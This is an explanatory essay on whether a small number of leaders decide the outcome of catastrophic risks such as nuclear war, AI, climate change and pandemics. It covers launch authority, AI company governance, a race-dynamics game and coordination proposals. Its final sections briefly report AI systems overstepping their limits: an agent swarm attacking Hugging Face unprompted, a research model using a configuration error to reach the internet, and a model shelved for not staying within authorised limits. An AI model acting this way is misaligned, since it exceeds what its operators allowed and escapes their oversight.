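# Whether a few decision-makers determine the outcome of global catastrophic risks, and what individuals can do

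## What the claim says and why it matters for individuals

A *global catastrophic risk* is the risk of an event that would seriously harm people across the world. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Many people who write about these risks believe the *concentration claim*, which is that a very small number of people determine the outcome. These people might include a president who can order a nuclear launch or the head of a company that builds AI models. Anyone deciding whether to donate money, join a campaign, talk to friends about the danger or change jobs has a practical reason to care whether the claim is true, and even more reason to care exactly what it means.

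Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, has put the claim bluntly. In February 2026, Daily Maverick columnist Steven Boykey Sidley quoted him as saying that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". He means, roughly, the heads of the leading AI companies. Harris had said nearly the same thing in November 2025 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, in an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. There he had a particular decision in mind. He had heard that a co-founder of one of these companies, whom he did not name, would accept a 20% chance of everybody dying for an 80% chance of utopia. This is hearsay about one man, but the version Sidley quotes attributes the view to the top AI leaders in general. Harris's complaint about consent doesn't depend on the anecdote.

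Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a gloomier picture in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025). He imagines a society in the late 2020s in which "most people are acutely aware of AI but powerless" and resent being bystanders to their own fate. This is part of a scenario he considers typical of how AI might lead to catastrophe, not his median forecast of how AI will go overall.

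Harris and Hobbhahn also disagree about how many people decide the outcome. Harris counts six. Hobbhahn counts the employees of AI companies and some people in government and the military, which comes to thousands, since OpenAI alone has a few thousand employees by Harris's own estimate. An ordinary person with the right skills could join Hobbhahn's group by taking a job, while practically nobody can join Harris's.

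Both men are worried about *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the United States Code, published by govinfo, Congress defines the term more narrowly, to cover only human extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explains one problem with a definition based on extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only when the universe runs down, so the catastrophe has to be dying out too early. The wider definition also covers disasters that leave people alive. Hobbhahn's list of dangers includes a single company or country using advanced AI to seize power. If nobody could ever undo the seizure, it would count as an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. The concentration of power would then be the catastrophe itself, as well as a cause of it.

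### Three meanings of "determine"

Much of the disagreement about whether a few decision-makers determine the outcome of global catastrophic risks comes from the word "determine". For example, a president might be able to order a nuclear launch alone, but a successor might act the same way, and voters could remove the president at the next election. People who agree on all this could still disagree about whether the president determines if there is a nuclear war.

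A few decision-makers do determine the outcome of global catastrophic risks in the sense of having *direct control*, the power to take or block the final step, such as ordering a launch or releasing a model. The president and very few others have this power.

*Counterfactual influence* is the difference between what happens with a given person in a position and what would have happened with the likely replacement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president in some crisis would launch with a probability of 10%, and that the likely successor, with the same advisers and war plans, would launch with a probability of 9%. The president's counterfactual influence on the launch is then one percentage point, and most of the danger would remain under the successor. If the successor's probability were 1%, the president's influence would be nine points even with the same launch procedure, so knowing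 who has formal authority is not enough to determine counterfactual influence.

People without direct control can also influence the outcome. A staff officer with no authority to launch anything may talk the military out of a plan to launch on an unconfirmed warning, and so lower the probability of catastrophe under every later president. How much difference a president makes also depends on the likely replacement, which is the opposing candidate for a voter on election day and the vice president, who probably agrees with the president about most things, for a legislator considering impeachment.

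*Accountability* is the degree to which others can reward, punish or remove a decision-maker. Voters can remove the president, but not in the minutes between an alarm and an order. Elections matter earlier, because they decide who gets the office and affect how much a president will risk in a confrontation that voters dislike. A president in a final term has less to fear from voters. The concentration claim can therefore be true of the president's direct control, false of the president's counterfactual influence, and partly true of the president's accountability.

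The same distinctions help with AI. Dario Amodei, one of the supposed few decision-makers, runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In a television interview in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI (CBS News). When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He was admitting that they are not accountable to voters, but investors, boards, customers, courts and regulators can all reward or punish a chief executive to some degree.

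On another podcast, which Fortune (2026) covered, Amodei spoke of "a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies". If these leaders got their jobs by luck, quite different people could have had them instead. But we can't tell from this whether those people would have acted differently, so the randomness isn't evidence that the particular leaders don't matter.

Harris's answer is in tension with his remark about the six. In passages from the November interview quoted in *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026), he blames a competitive logic that pushes every company to take shortcuts and care as little as possible about safety. This is a *race dynamic*, in which each competitor takes risks it would rather avoid because it expects the others to take them. Hobbhahn builds his scenario on the same idea. In it, at least three AI developers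 are within six months of each other, none of them stops, and they all say afterwards that a rival or the military left them no choice. If competition does force these decisions, anyone who replaced the six would be forced into them too, so each of the six has a great deal of direct control but little counterfactual influence. Harris's two claims are consistent only if he means the six as a group, because one company that slows down alone may just lose its place, whereas all of them slowing down together would change the outcome.

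Accountability may also change. Harris expects governments to need their citizens less as AI companies supply more of the national income, and he told the same interviewer that this is "the last moment that human political power will matter". His prediction is contestable, but if he is right, evidence about how well voters controlled past governments will be a less reliable guide to future ones.

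The idea of a final step applies less well outside nuclear weapons and AI. Climate change has no final step because warming results from a vast number of decisions to burn fuel. Nobody directly controls it in the strict sense, although some governments and firms have far more influence than others. An engineered pandemic does have a final step, but the person who takes it might be a laboratory worker unknown to voters. Showing that the concentration claim holds for nuclear launches therefore does very little to show that it holds for pandemics.

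### What one more person can add

For a person who isn't one of the few decision-makers, the useful quantity is *marginal impact*, the difference made by one more person, hour or dollar, given what everyone else is doing. What everyone else is doing matters a lot. The first full-time researcher on a neglected problem may have a very different marginal impact from the five-hundredth, even if they are equally talented and work equally hard.

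People often confuse having a marginal impact with being *pivotal*, which means making a choice that alone changes the collective result. A single voter in a presidential election is almost never pivotal. Voting can still have a high *expected value*, the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability, if the result matters enough to make up for the tiny chance of changing it.

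People can try to influence decisions from the outside through advocacy or public awareness work. *Advocacy* asks officials or companies for a particular decision. *Public awareness work* changes what the general public knows or cares about, without asking for a particular decision. A street protest can be both. Pressing legislators to require a second official's consent before the president can launch nuclear weapons is advocacy. Making a film about what a nuclear war would be like is public awareness work, and Harris thinks one such film, *The Day After*, helped prepare the way for arms control between Reagan and Gorbachev.

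Awareness can lower a risk only if it can influence a decision. The public Hobbhahn imagines has plenty of awareness but does not organise to demand anything specific. AI keeps changing so many parts of life at once that the public's anger has no single target.

### Three conclusions people draw

The concentration claim doesn't by itself show that nothing can be done, though some people draw that conclusion. Even if a few people have direct control, the conclusion follows only if nobody else can influence who those people are, what they want, or what happens to them afterwards. Presidential elections are a counterexample, at least in principle, because millions of people with no nuclear launch authority choose who will have it.

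Hobbhahn's scenario supports giving up less well than it first appears to. He *supposes* that no powerful social movement arises and that, at first, AI is not a core issue for most voters. Powerlessness follows fairly naturally from those assumptions, so the scenario is not evidence that a movement would have failed. Hobbhahn himself wants more people to switch to "triage mode", meaning work that could plausibly reduce the risk within about a year. Harris argues against giving up more directly. He says that belief in inevitability among the people who build and fund AI helps to bring the result about, and he points to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He also thinks the six get away with it mainly because most people don't know what is going on, which is an empirical claim that could be wrong.

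Others conclude that effort should go to *reaching the few*, by persuading them, advising them or working for them. This works only if the few can change the outcome by choosing differently. A president can be persuaded to adopt a more cautious launch policy, but a successor can drop it. A chief executive who is persuaded to slow down may lose the job or fall behind rivals who keep going. Powerful people also have many advisers already, so one more may add little. Harris does some of this work himself. In Center for Humane Technology's *The Race to Build God* (2026), he and his colleague Daniel Barcay describe a week of panels at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where they could run into heads of state and chief executives on the street. But Harris adds that they don't expect all the change to happen at Davos, and says that people will have to demand a different future.

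The remaining conclusion is that someone should *take power from the few*. Amodei leans this way when he calls for regulation. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 that the future of AI should not depend on "the whims of a few billionaires". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said that power in a few hands goes against democratic principles. Sidley argues that the public has a legitimate claim to a say in how any system that shapes billions of lives is governed.

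Most of these are arguments about legitimacy, and they would stand even if the few decided wisely. Whether spreading power would also reduce the danger depends on how the power is divided. Suppose two officials would each order a mistaken launch with a probability of 1%, independently of each other. If both have to agree, the chance of a mistaken launch falls to 0.01%. If either can act alone, it rises to about 2%. Real officials looking at the same false alarm would not judge it independently, so requiring a second signature would reduce the risk by less than this. "Spread the power" can mean either arrangement. For AI, it could mean giving more people a veto over the release of a dangerous model, or giving more people the model itself. Sidley, who wants a vote, concedes that he has no idea what question would be on the ballot.

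The three conclusions rest on different views about what determines the outcome. The first is that a few people determine it, because those with direct control would act differently from their likely replacements and hardly anyone can hold them to account. The second is that competition and the spread of technology determine it, because rivals push whoever is in charge towards the same risks while more and more people gain the means to cause a catastrophe. The third is that the public limits what the few can do, through elections, protest and leaders' need for other people's cooperation. A person could consistently hold the first view about nuclear launches and the second about AI.

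## The view that a few people decide

Supporters of this view argue it best one risk at a time, because "a few" means something different for each. For nuclear weapons, it means the leaders of nine countries and anyone whose agreement they need. For AI, it means the people in charge of about ten companies, and for climate change, a few dozen fossil fuel producers. Nobody knows how many people could start an engineered pandemic.

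### Nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. SIPRI's press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and Russia and the United States owned around 83% of those. Each of the two countries also has more than a thousand retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. Including these, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts their share of all warheads at almost 86%.

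Most nuclear warheads are in storage. Between 2,100 and 2,200 are on missiles kept on high alert, and nearly all of these are Russian or American, so two governments control almost every weapon that anyone could fire within minutes.

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Truman took this power in August 1945, partly to limit what his generals could do, and the National Security Council made it official policy in 1948. No law requires the president to consult anyone. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the president could give the order even if every adviser in the room objected.

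Officials designed the launch procedure for a Soviet surprise attack, and its timetable depends on a missile's flight time. That is roughly thirty minutes from Russia to the continental United States, according to *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher's guide for the Council on Foreign Relations. American satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would pass the data to command centres in Colorado Springs, Omaha and the Pentagon, where duty teams would judge how confident they were that an attack was under way and tell their commanders. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led Strategic Command, which controls US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officers would normally bring increasingly senior people into a conference and add the president only if necessary. If the attack was unexpected and looked massive, they would probably call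 the president immediately.

About ten minutes after launch, ground radars could detect the missiles in flight. Radar works on a different physical principle from the satellites' infrared sensors, so whatever fooled one would be less likely to fool the other. Aides would probably be moving the president somewhere safer by then, while whichever advisers they could reach joined the call. Once the president wanted to discuss striking back, the officer running the Pentagon's command centre would convene a formal "nuclear decision conference". The head of Strategic Command would probably go through the options in the "black book", which a military aide carries wherever the president goes. After President Carter complained that the war plans were too dense, officials cut them down to a list that a former aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president could pick an option, ask for a different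 one or do nothing. If the president authenticated an order to launch, the Pentagon would send it to the missile crews and submarines.

How much of the half hour would be left for the decision is uncertain. Dumbacher says the president would have "only a few moments". Ankit Panda estimates perhaps 15 minutes, according to *The wages of a nuclear war*, a review of his book in Engelsberg Ideas. Waiting for the radars to check the satellites' warning would leave the president less time to choose, but deciding sooner would mean relying on the satellites alone.

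The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) objects that hardly any situation calls for such a fast decision. The United States keeps most of its nuclear weapons on submarines that an enemy would be very unlikely to destroy, so it could absorb an attack and retaliate later. Dumbacher confirms that current policy allows a president to do this. A president who wants to strike first, with no missiles on the way, has no deadline. The thirty-minute flight time is therefore a poor reason for giving the president sole authority in most situations. But the president legally has that authority whether or not the decision is urgent.

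According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officers may advise the president on a nuclear launch but then have to transmit and carry out the order. Some of them could physically delay it or refuse. Service members only have to obey *legal* orders, so the Union of Concerned Scientists slightly overstates the case when it says these officers would have no legal basis to delay or refuse. However, military lawyers check the options in the black book in advance, so an officer would find it hard to argue that one of them was unlawful in itself.

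In *Pressing the Button* (2019), Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the legal or political *authority* to use nuclear weapons from the physical *ability* to use them. One person may have all the authority, but the ability is always spread over a chain of people, and at many points two of them have to act together. At least one American submarine captain has indicated he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order came in peacetime. Lewis and Tertrais still expect crews to obey in the vast majority of cases, especially during a crisis. Individual officers have stopped apparent steps towards nuclear war, but in the best-known cases they were not defying an order from their head of state.

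The only wartime use of nuclear weapons is also hard to attribute to one decision-maker. In April 1945, two weeks into his presidency, Truman read a memo by Leslie Groves, the general in charge of building the bomb. Groves took it for granted that the United States would use it, and wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". The written order sent to the air force in July cited the approval of the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff, not the president's. Knight-Boyle sides with historians who think that Truman inherited the decision more than he made it, though she adds that he could have prevented the bombings and chose not to. Today, too, a small group shapes the decision rather than the president alone, since planners work out the president's options long before any crisis.

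Other nuclear states divide the decision differently, and outsiders know some of the arrangements only roughly. The leaders of France and North Korea can order a strike alone, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. In Russia the president, defence minister and chief of the general staff all have access to the codes. The organisation thinks all three probably have to approve a strike, but Lewis and Tertrais class Russia and France as the systems closest to the American one. A Chinese military text from 2004 suggests that the authority lies with the Central Military Commission, or perhaps with its chair alone, now Xi Jinping. In India only a political council can authorise a strike, and Euronews (2017) reports that the prime minister, who chairs it, makes the final decision.

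Lewis and Tertrais found that Britain, Pakistan and Israel also expect the decision to use nuclear weapons to be collective, even where the prime minister could legally act alone. They found no evidence that adversaries take such countries' threats less seriously. If they are right, deterrence doesn't require a single decision-maker, and the United States could make its president consult others with little downside.

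How a country stores its warheads also matters. China has long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so more people have to take more steps before it can launch. But Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 China may have deployed up to 34 of its roughly 620 warheads with its operational forces. If China deploys more, Xi or his successor will be able to launch quickly, as the American and Russian presidents already can.

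Nuclear weapons therefore fit the concentration claim very well, at least as a claim about direct control. Across all nine nuclear-armed states, between nine and a few dozen people in total must agree before their own country can launch.

### AI

The final step for AI is usually the release of a model, although a company can also do harm with a model it uses only internally. In late 2026 about ten companies build general-purpose models at or near the frontier. Five are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The others are Chinese and include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The total depends on how close to the leader a company must be to count, and a strict cutoff might leave only three or four.

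Who can order or stop a release differs from company to company. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, but they leave others to run it. Elon Musk controls xAI through his rocket company SpaceX, which absorbed it in 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic have put more formal checks on their chief executives. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, and its safety committee can halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this power a condition of letting OpenAI restructure in 2025. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can appoint a majority of the board.

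It is hard to know whether such checks would hold against a determined chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days because nearly all of the company's several hundred employees had threatened to leave. They turned out to have more real power than the board, despite its formal authority. Employees may lose that power if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, because fewer people inside each company will be in a position to notice a bad decision, object to it or tell a journalist.

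Governments could also give themselves the power to block a launch. China's internet regulator vets public chatbots before they launch, but no American law requires a developer to get the government's permission.

Computing power is also concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance in their data and China about 15%. The share owned by companies, rather than governments or universities, grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. These figures are rough because the data cover only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers and end in early 2025. The supply chain is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. This gives a partial veto to some people who don't build AI models, such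 as the American officials who decide which chips China may buy.

Experts on AI risk also put most of the responsibility on a few kinds of organisation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI got a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. "Governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies, got similar ratings. The category that includes the general public got 2 or 3 on most risks, and one participant wrote that such people "lack both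 the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

Saeri and colleagues asked the 272 experts for a single rating of responsibility, which they defined as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. They acknowledge that they did not separate who could act, who should act and who would be pivotal, so the ratings don't show that the experts endorsed the concentration claim. An expert who thought that ordinary voters could do a great deal about AI, but shouldn't have to, might well have given the public a 2. The "governance actors" category also includes every government and regulator in the world, which is far more than a few people.

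The survey is better evidence that AI experts worry about the concentration of power itself. They gave the centralisation of power through AI an 18% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new action. The survey defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do.

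### Fossil fuels

InfluenceMap, a think tank, runs the Carbon Majors database, which traces carbon dioxide emissions back to the companies that extracted the fuel or made the cement. According to its January 2026 edition, 32 producers accounted for half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, down from 36 the year before. Saudi Aramco is the largest, and governments control 17 of the top 20. Many of these decision-makers are therefore ministers and ruling families, whom shareholder campaigns can't influence.

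One objection is that these companies respond to demand. Most of the emissions in the database come from customers burning the fuel, and the same tonne of carbon dioxide could equally be attributed to the driver, the power station or the country where the fuel was burned. If a producer stops pumping, its customers may also switch to another producer. If a company whose fuel is responsible for 4% of emissions shut down and its rivals replaced three quarters of that fuel, emissions would fall by only 1%. The database measures how concentrated production is, which is a poor guide to how much any single producer's decisions change total emissions.

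If the 32 producers all cut output at once, however, their rivals couldn't make up the difference quickly, so prices would rise and people would burn less fuel. Oil-exporting countries have often cut production together to raise prices, though never to protect the climate. Producers also influence demand and the laws that govern it. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, but the company spent years publicly casting doubt on climate science. The objection therefore weakens the case for blaming climate change on a few producers, but it doesn't make their customers equally responsible.

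Even so, the producers have influence that works over decades rather than direct control, and they share that influence with the governments of a few large economies. The United States, China and the European Union account for more than half of all carbon dioxide emitted so far.

### Engineered pandemics

Small groups and lone individuals far outnumber governments, which could make them the main danger with pathogens. *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* (2020), by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, then both at Oxford, tests this idea with a simple model. It treats a deliberate biological attack as a chain of steps. Attackers need an idea of what to make, then have to make and test it without being detected, and finally scale it up until it can do harm across the world. Failure at any step ends the attempt, and attackers with more money, staff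 and equipment are more likely to get through each one.

The expected number of successful attacks from a type of actor is the number of such actors, multiplied by the probability that each one tries and by the probability of success at each step. The last factor matters most, because a small disadvantage at each step compounds into a large one over the whole chain. The table below uses invented numbers to compare 10,000 weak actors, each with a 10% chance of getting through any step, with 10 strong actors, each with a 90% chance. It assumes that all of them try.

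| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes, 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |

If an attack took only one step, the 10,000 weak actors together would be far more dangerous than the 10 strong ones. With four steps, the strong actors are several times as dangerous as the weak ones. Sandberg and Nelson similarly conclude that a few powerful actors can pose more danger than a great many weak ones if the chain of steps is long and difficult enough.

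The history of biological weapons fits this view reasonably well. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and, as far as anyone knows, infected nobody. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons and produced anthrax by the tonne.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions, one of which is how hard the steps are. If technology raises the weak actors' chance of success at each of four steps from 10% to 20%, their expected successes rise from 1 to 16, and they become the greater danger again. Sandberg and Nelson accept that this could happen, and the spread of destructive technology is the main reason some people reject the view that a few decide.

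The other is motive, which is the weakest part of the case for concentration. Governments have little reason to start a pandemic that would kill their own citizens, while a few cults and individuals have wanted to kill as many people as possible. With the numbers in the table, weak actors would match strong ones over four steps if they were only about seven times as likely to try.

An accident or an insider can release a dangerous pathogen that a government never meant to release. A government laboratory that makes such a pathogen has already completed the hardest steps, and a leak requires no wish to kill anyone. Anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. It could not have caused a pandemic, because anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, but other pathogens do. A member of staff may also want to kill people when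 the government doesn't. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. In such cases a few institutions hold the resources, but the person who takes the final step can be quite junior.

### Luke Kemp's explanation

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, thinks all these risks have the same source. In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he attributes nuclear weapons, climate change and AI to a "very small number of secretive, highly wealthy, powerful groups", naming the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry. A summary of one of his earlier articles, on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the cause as "secretive, unchecked, power".

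Kemp argues against the idea that humanity at large is to blame because people are greedy and violent by nature. Wismayer describes Kemp's reasoning in *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile for the magazine *Noema*. Kemp starts with a 2013 review by the anthropologists Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli of almost 3,000 skeletons from more than 400 prehistoric sites, which found just one case of mass conflict. If people were naturally inclined to large-scale violence, there should have been many more. Kemp infers that large-scale war came with hierarchy. He thinks hierarchies grew where rulers could seize and store resources such as grain, monopolise the best weapons, and stop people from leaving. In his view, people with high levels of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism then rose through these hierarchies, and each new power pushed its neighbours into an arms race.

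Kemp sees the same conditions today, with data and fossil fuels in place of grain, thermonuclear weapons and autonomous drones in place of bronze swords, and borders and mass surveillance making escape harder than ever. He has also compiled a dataset of 300 states over five thousand years and reports that signs of growing inequality appeared before almost every decline or collapse.

Kemp's argument is more convincing about who builds dangerous things than about who decides what happens next. Very few people chose to build a hydrogen bomb, and the public had no say. But his "groups" are whole industries with millions of employees, so his claim is much weaker than Harris's claim about six people. Secrecy also describes nuclear planning and what oil companies knew about the climate better than it describes AI, where several leading executives regularly discuss the danger in public.

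The few who sell fossil fuels are imposing a risk, but they are also supplying something their customers want. Kemp readily agreed with Wismayer that vaccines, low infant mortality and mass literacy are achievements that came largely with industrialisation. Cheap energy helped to pay for them, and billions of people would object if it disappeared tomorrow.

If hierarchies systematically promote ruthless people, as Kemp argues, then whoever replaces a ruthless leader will probably be ruthless too. Individual leaders would then have little counterfactual influence, and changing the people at the top would not help much. Kemp's evidence for the personality claim is thin, however. He told Wismayer that the best place to find a psychopath is prison and the second best is the boardroom, but this doesn't establish much about the people who run AI companies or nuclear states. His remedy is to let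 randomly chosen citizens make decisions about catastrophic risks, which makes sense if the hierarchy is at fault and not just the people in charge of it.

### Eruptions and natural pandemics

The claim that a few people decide the outcome fits worst when nobody causes the event, as with a volcanic eruption or a natural pandemic that starts when a virus passes from an animal to a farmer. In these cases, people control only the preparation and the response.

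After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, the next summer was so cold that harvests failed in Europe and North America. If a larger eruption happened now, the number of deaths would depend on how much food countries had stored, whether exporters kept selling grain and who paid to feed the hungry. Dozens of governments would make those decisions, along with traders and aid agencies. In a natural pandemic, a few people can matter a great deal at the beginning, such as a local official who hides the first cases. Later, the outcome depends on whether hundreds of millions of people stay at home or get vaccinated.

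The table below compares the risks. The numbers of people are approximate, and for engineered pandemics nobody has a good estimate.

| Risk | People with direct control | Time to decide | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch by the United States | One | Minutes after a warning; no deadline for a first strike | Nobody, unless officers refuse an illegal order or disobey a legal one |
| Nuclear launch by another state | One in France and North Korea; one or a few elsewhere | Minutes where missiles are on alert; longer where warheads are in storage | Perhaps two other officials in Russia; in practice, senior colleagues in India, Pakistan, Israel and the UK |
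| Release of a frontier AI model | One or a few at each of about ten companies | Usually weeks or months | The board or a safety committee at some companies; the regulator in China |
| Climate change | Nobody, though 32 producers supply the fuel and cement behind half of emissions | Years to decades | Governments, for production and use on their own territory |
| Engineered pandemic | Unknown; mostly staff of well-equipped laboratories | Months or years of preparation | Laboratory managers, funders and regulators before a release; nobody afterwards |
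| Volcanic eruption or natural pandemic | Nobody controls the event; many people control the response | Years to prepare; days or weeks to respond | Each government, over its own response |

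## The view that competition and spreading technology decide

Leaders may have less control over the outcome than their formal powers suggest. A chief executive can refuse to release a dangerous AI model, but if a rival will release a similar one next month, the refusal delays the danger by only a month. Technology may also give so many people the means to cause a catastrophe that it no longer matters much how wisely a few leaders act.

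### A race between two companies

Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, each choose whether to slow down or speed up. The table gives invented scores for how good each result is for each company, counting its profits and its share of the danger.

| | Birch slows down | Birch speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 1, Birch 4 |
| Alder speeds up | Alder 4, Birch 1 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

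If Birch slows down, Alder gets 3 by slowing down and 4 by speeding up. If Birch speeds up, Alder gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by speeding up. Alder does better by speeding up either way, and so does Birch. They end up with 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Replacing Alder's chief executive would make no difference if the new one cared about the same things.

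A binding rule can change the result. Suppose a regulator fines companies 2 points for speeding up. Alder then gets 2 instead of 4 for speeding up if Birch slows down, and 0 instead of 2 if Birch speeds up too. Slowing down is now better in both cases, so neither company has to trust the other. The regulator doesn't need to catch every offender. Without the fine, speeding up gains a company 1 point, so a 2-point fine is enough if the chance of getting caught is above 50%.

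Verification can help even without a fine. Suppose the scores are monthly and each company promises to go slowly for as long as the other does. If both keep the promise for a year, Alder gets 36. If Alder cheats from the start and Birch finds out after two months and speeds up too, Alder gets 4 a month for two months and 2 a month for the other ten, for a total of 28. If Birch takes eight months to find out, Alder gets 40. Alder gains by cheating only if it can hide it for more than six months, so an inspector who would notice within weeks gives Alder a reason to keep the promise. This fails if Alder expects to win the race during the hidden months, because Birch could not retaliate.

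The result also depends on how dangerous the companies think speed is. If speeding up alone would get Alder only 2.5, because Alder would suffer in the catastrophe too, then its best choice is to slow down whenever Birch does. Each company needs only to be confident that the other will slow down. A chief executive who publicly slows down first could change the result, so persuading one leader matters far more here than in the original race.

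Real competitors can also change the rules. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, argue that the prisoner's dilemma is often too narrow a model for such problems, because it usually assumes a few players and fixed rules. Humans, unusually among animals, build systems that let large numbers of strangers cooperate flexibly.

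### What the AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This matches the race game, in which a company that is far ahead can slow down and keep its place. But the change shows what Anthropic was willing to promise, and the company may have been able to do more. It already had strong competitors when it made the original pledge.

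In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for coordination. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes two developments that changed his mind about the speed of AI development. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make models safer, but he didn't want to halt training.

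Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators do the same job as the inspector in the race game, and Amodei called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He said that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

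Rival chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). This is some evidence that the leaders would prefer everyone to slow down, but it isn't strong, because praising an essay doesn't commit them to anything. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and a slowdown that keeps everyone in place benefits whoever is in front. Musk had less to gain from this, but he also said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

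Governments were less keen. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, and China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei also wants to keep China behind, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A pact between American companies would therefore cover only part of the race, and would last only as long as the companies believed their lead over China was safe.

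The strongest evidence against the race view is that OpenAI has slowed down alone, which a company in the original race game would never do. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped one kind of training for two weeks, as Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). No law required any of this, and OpenAI's rivals were close behind.

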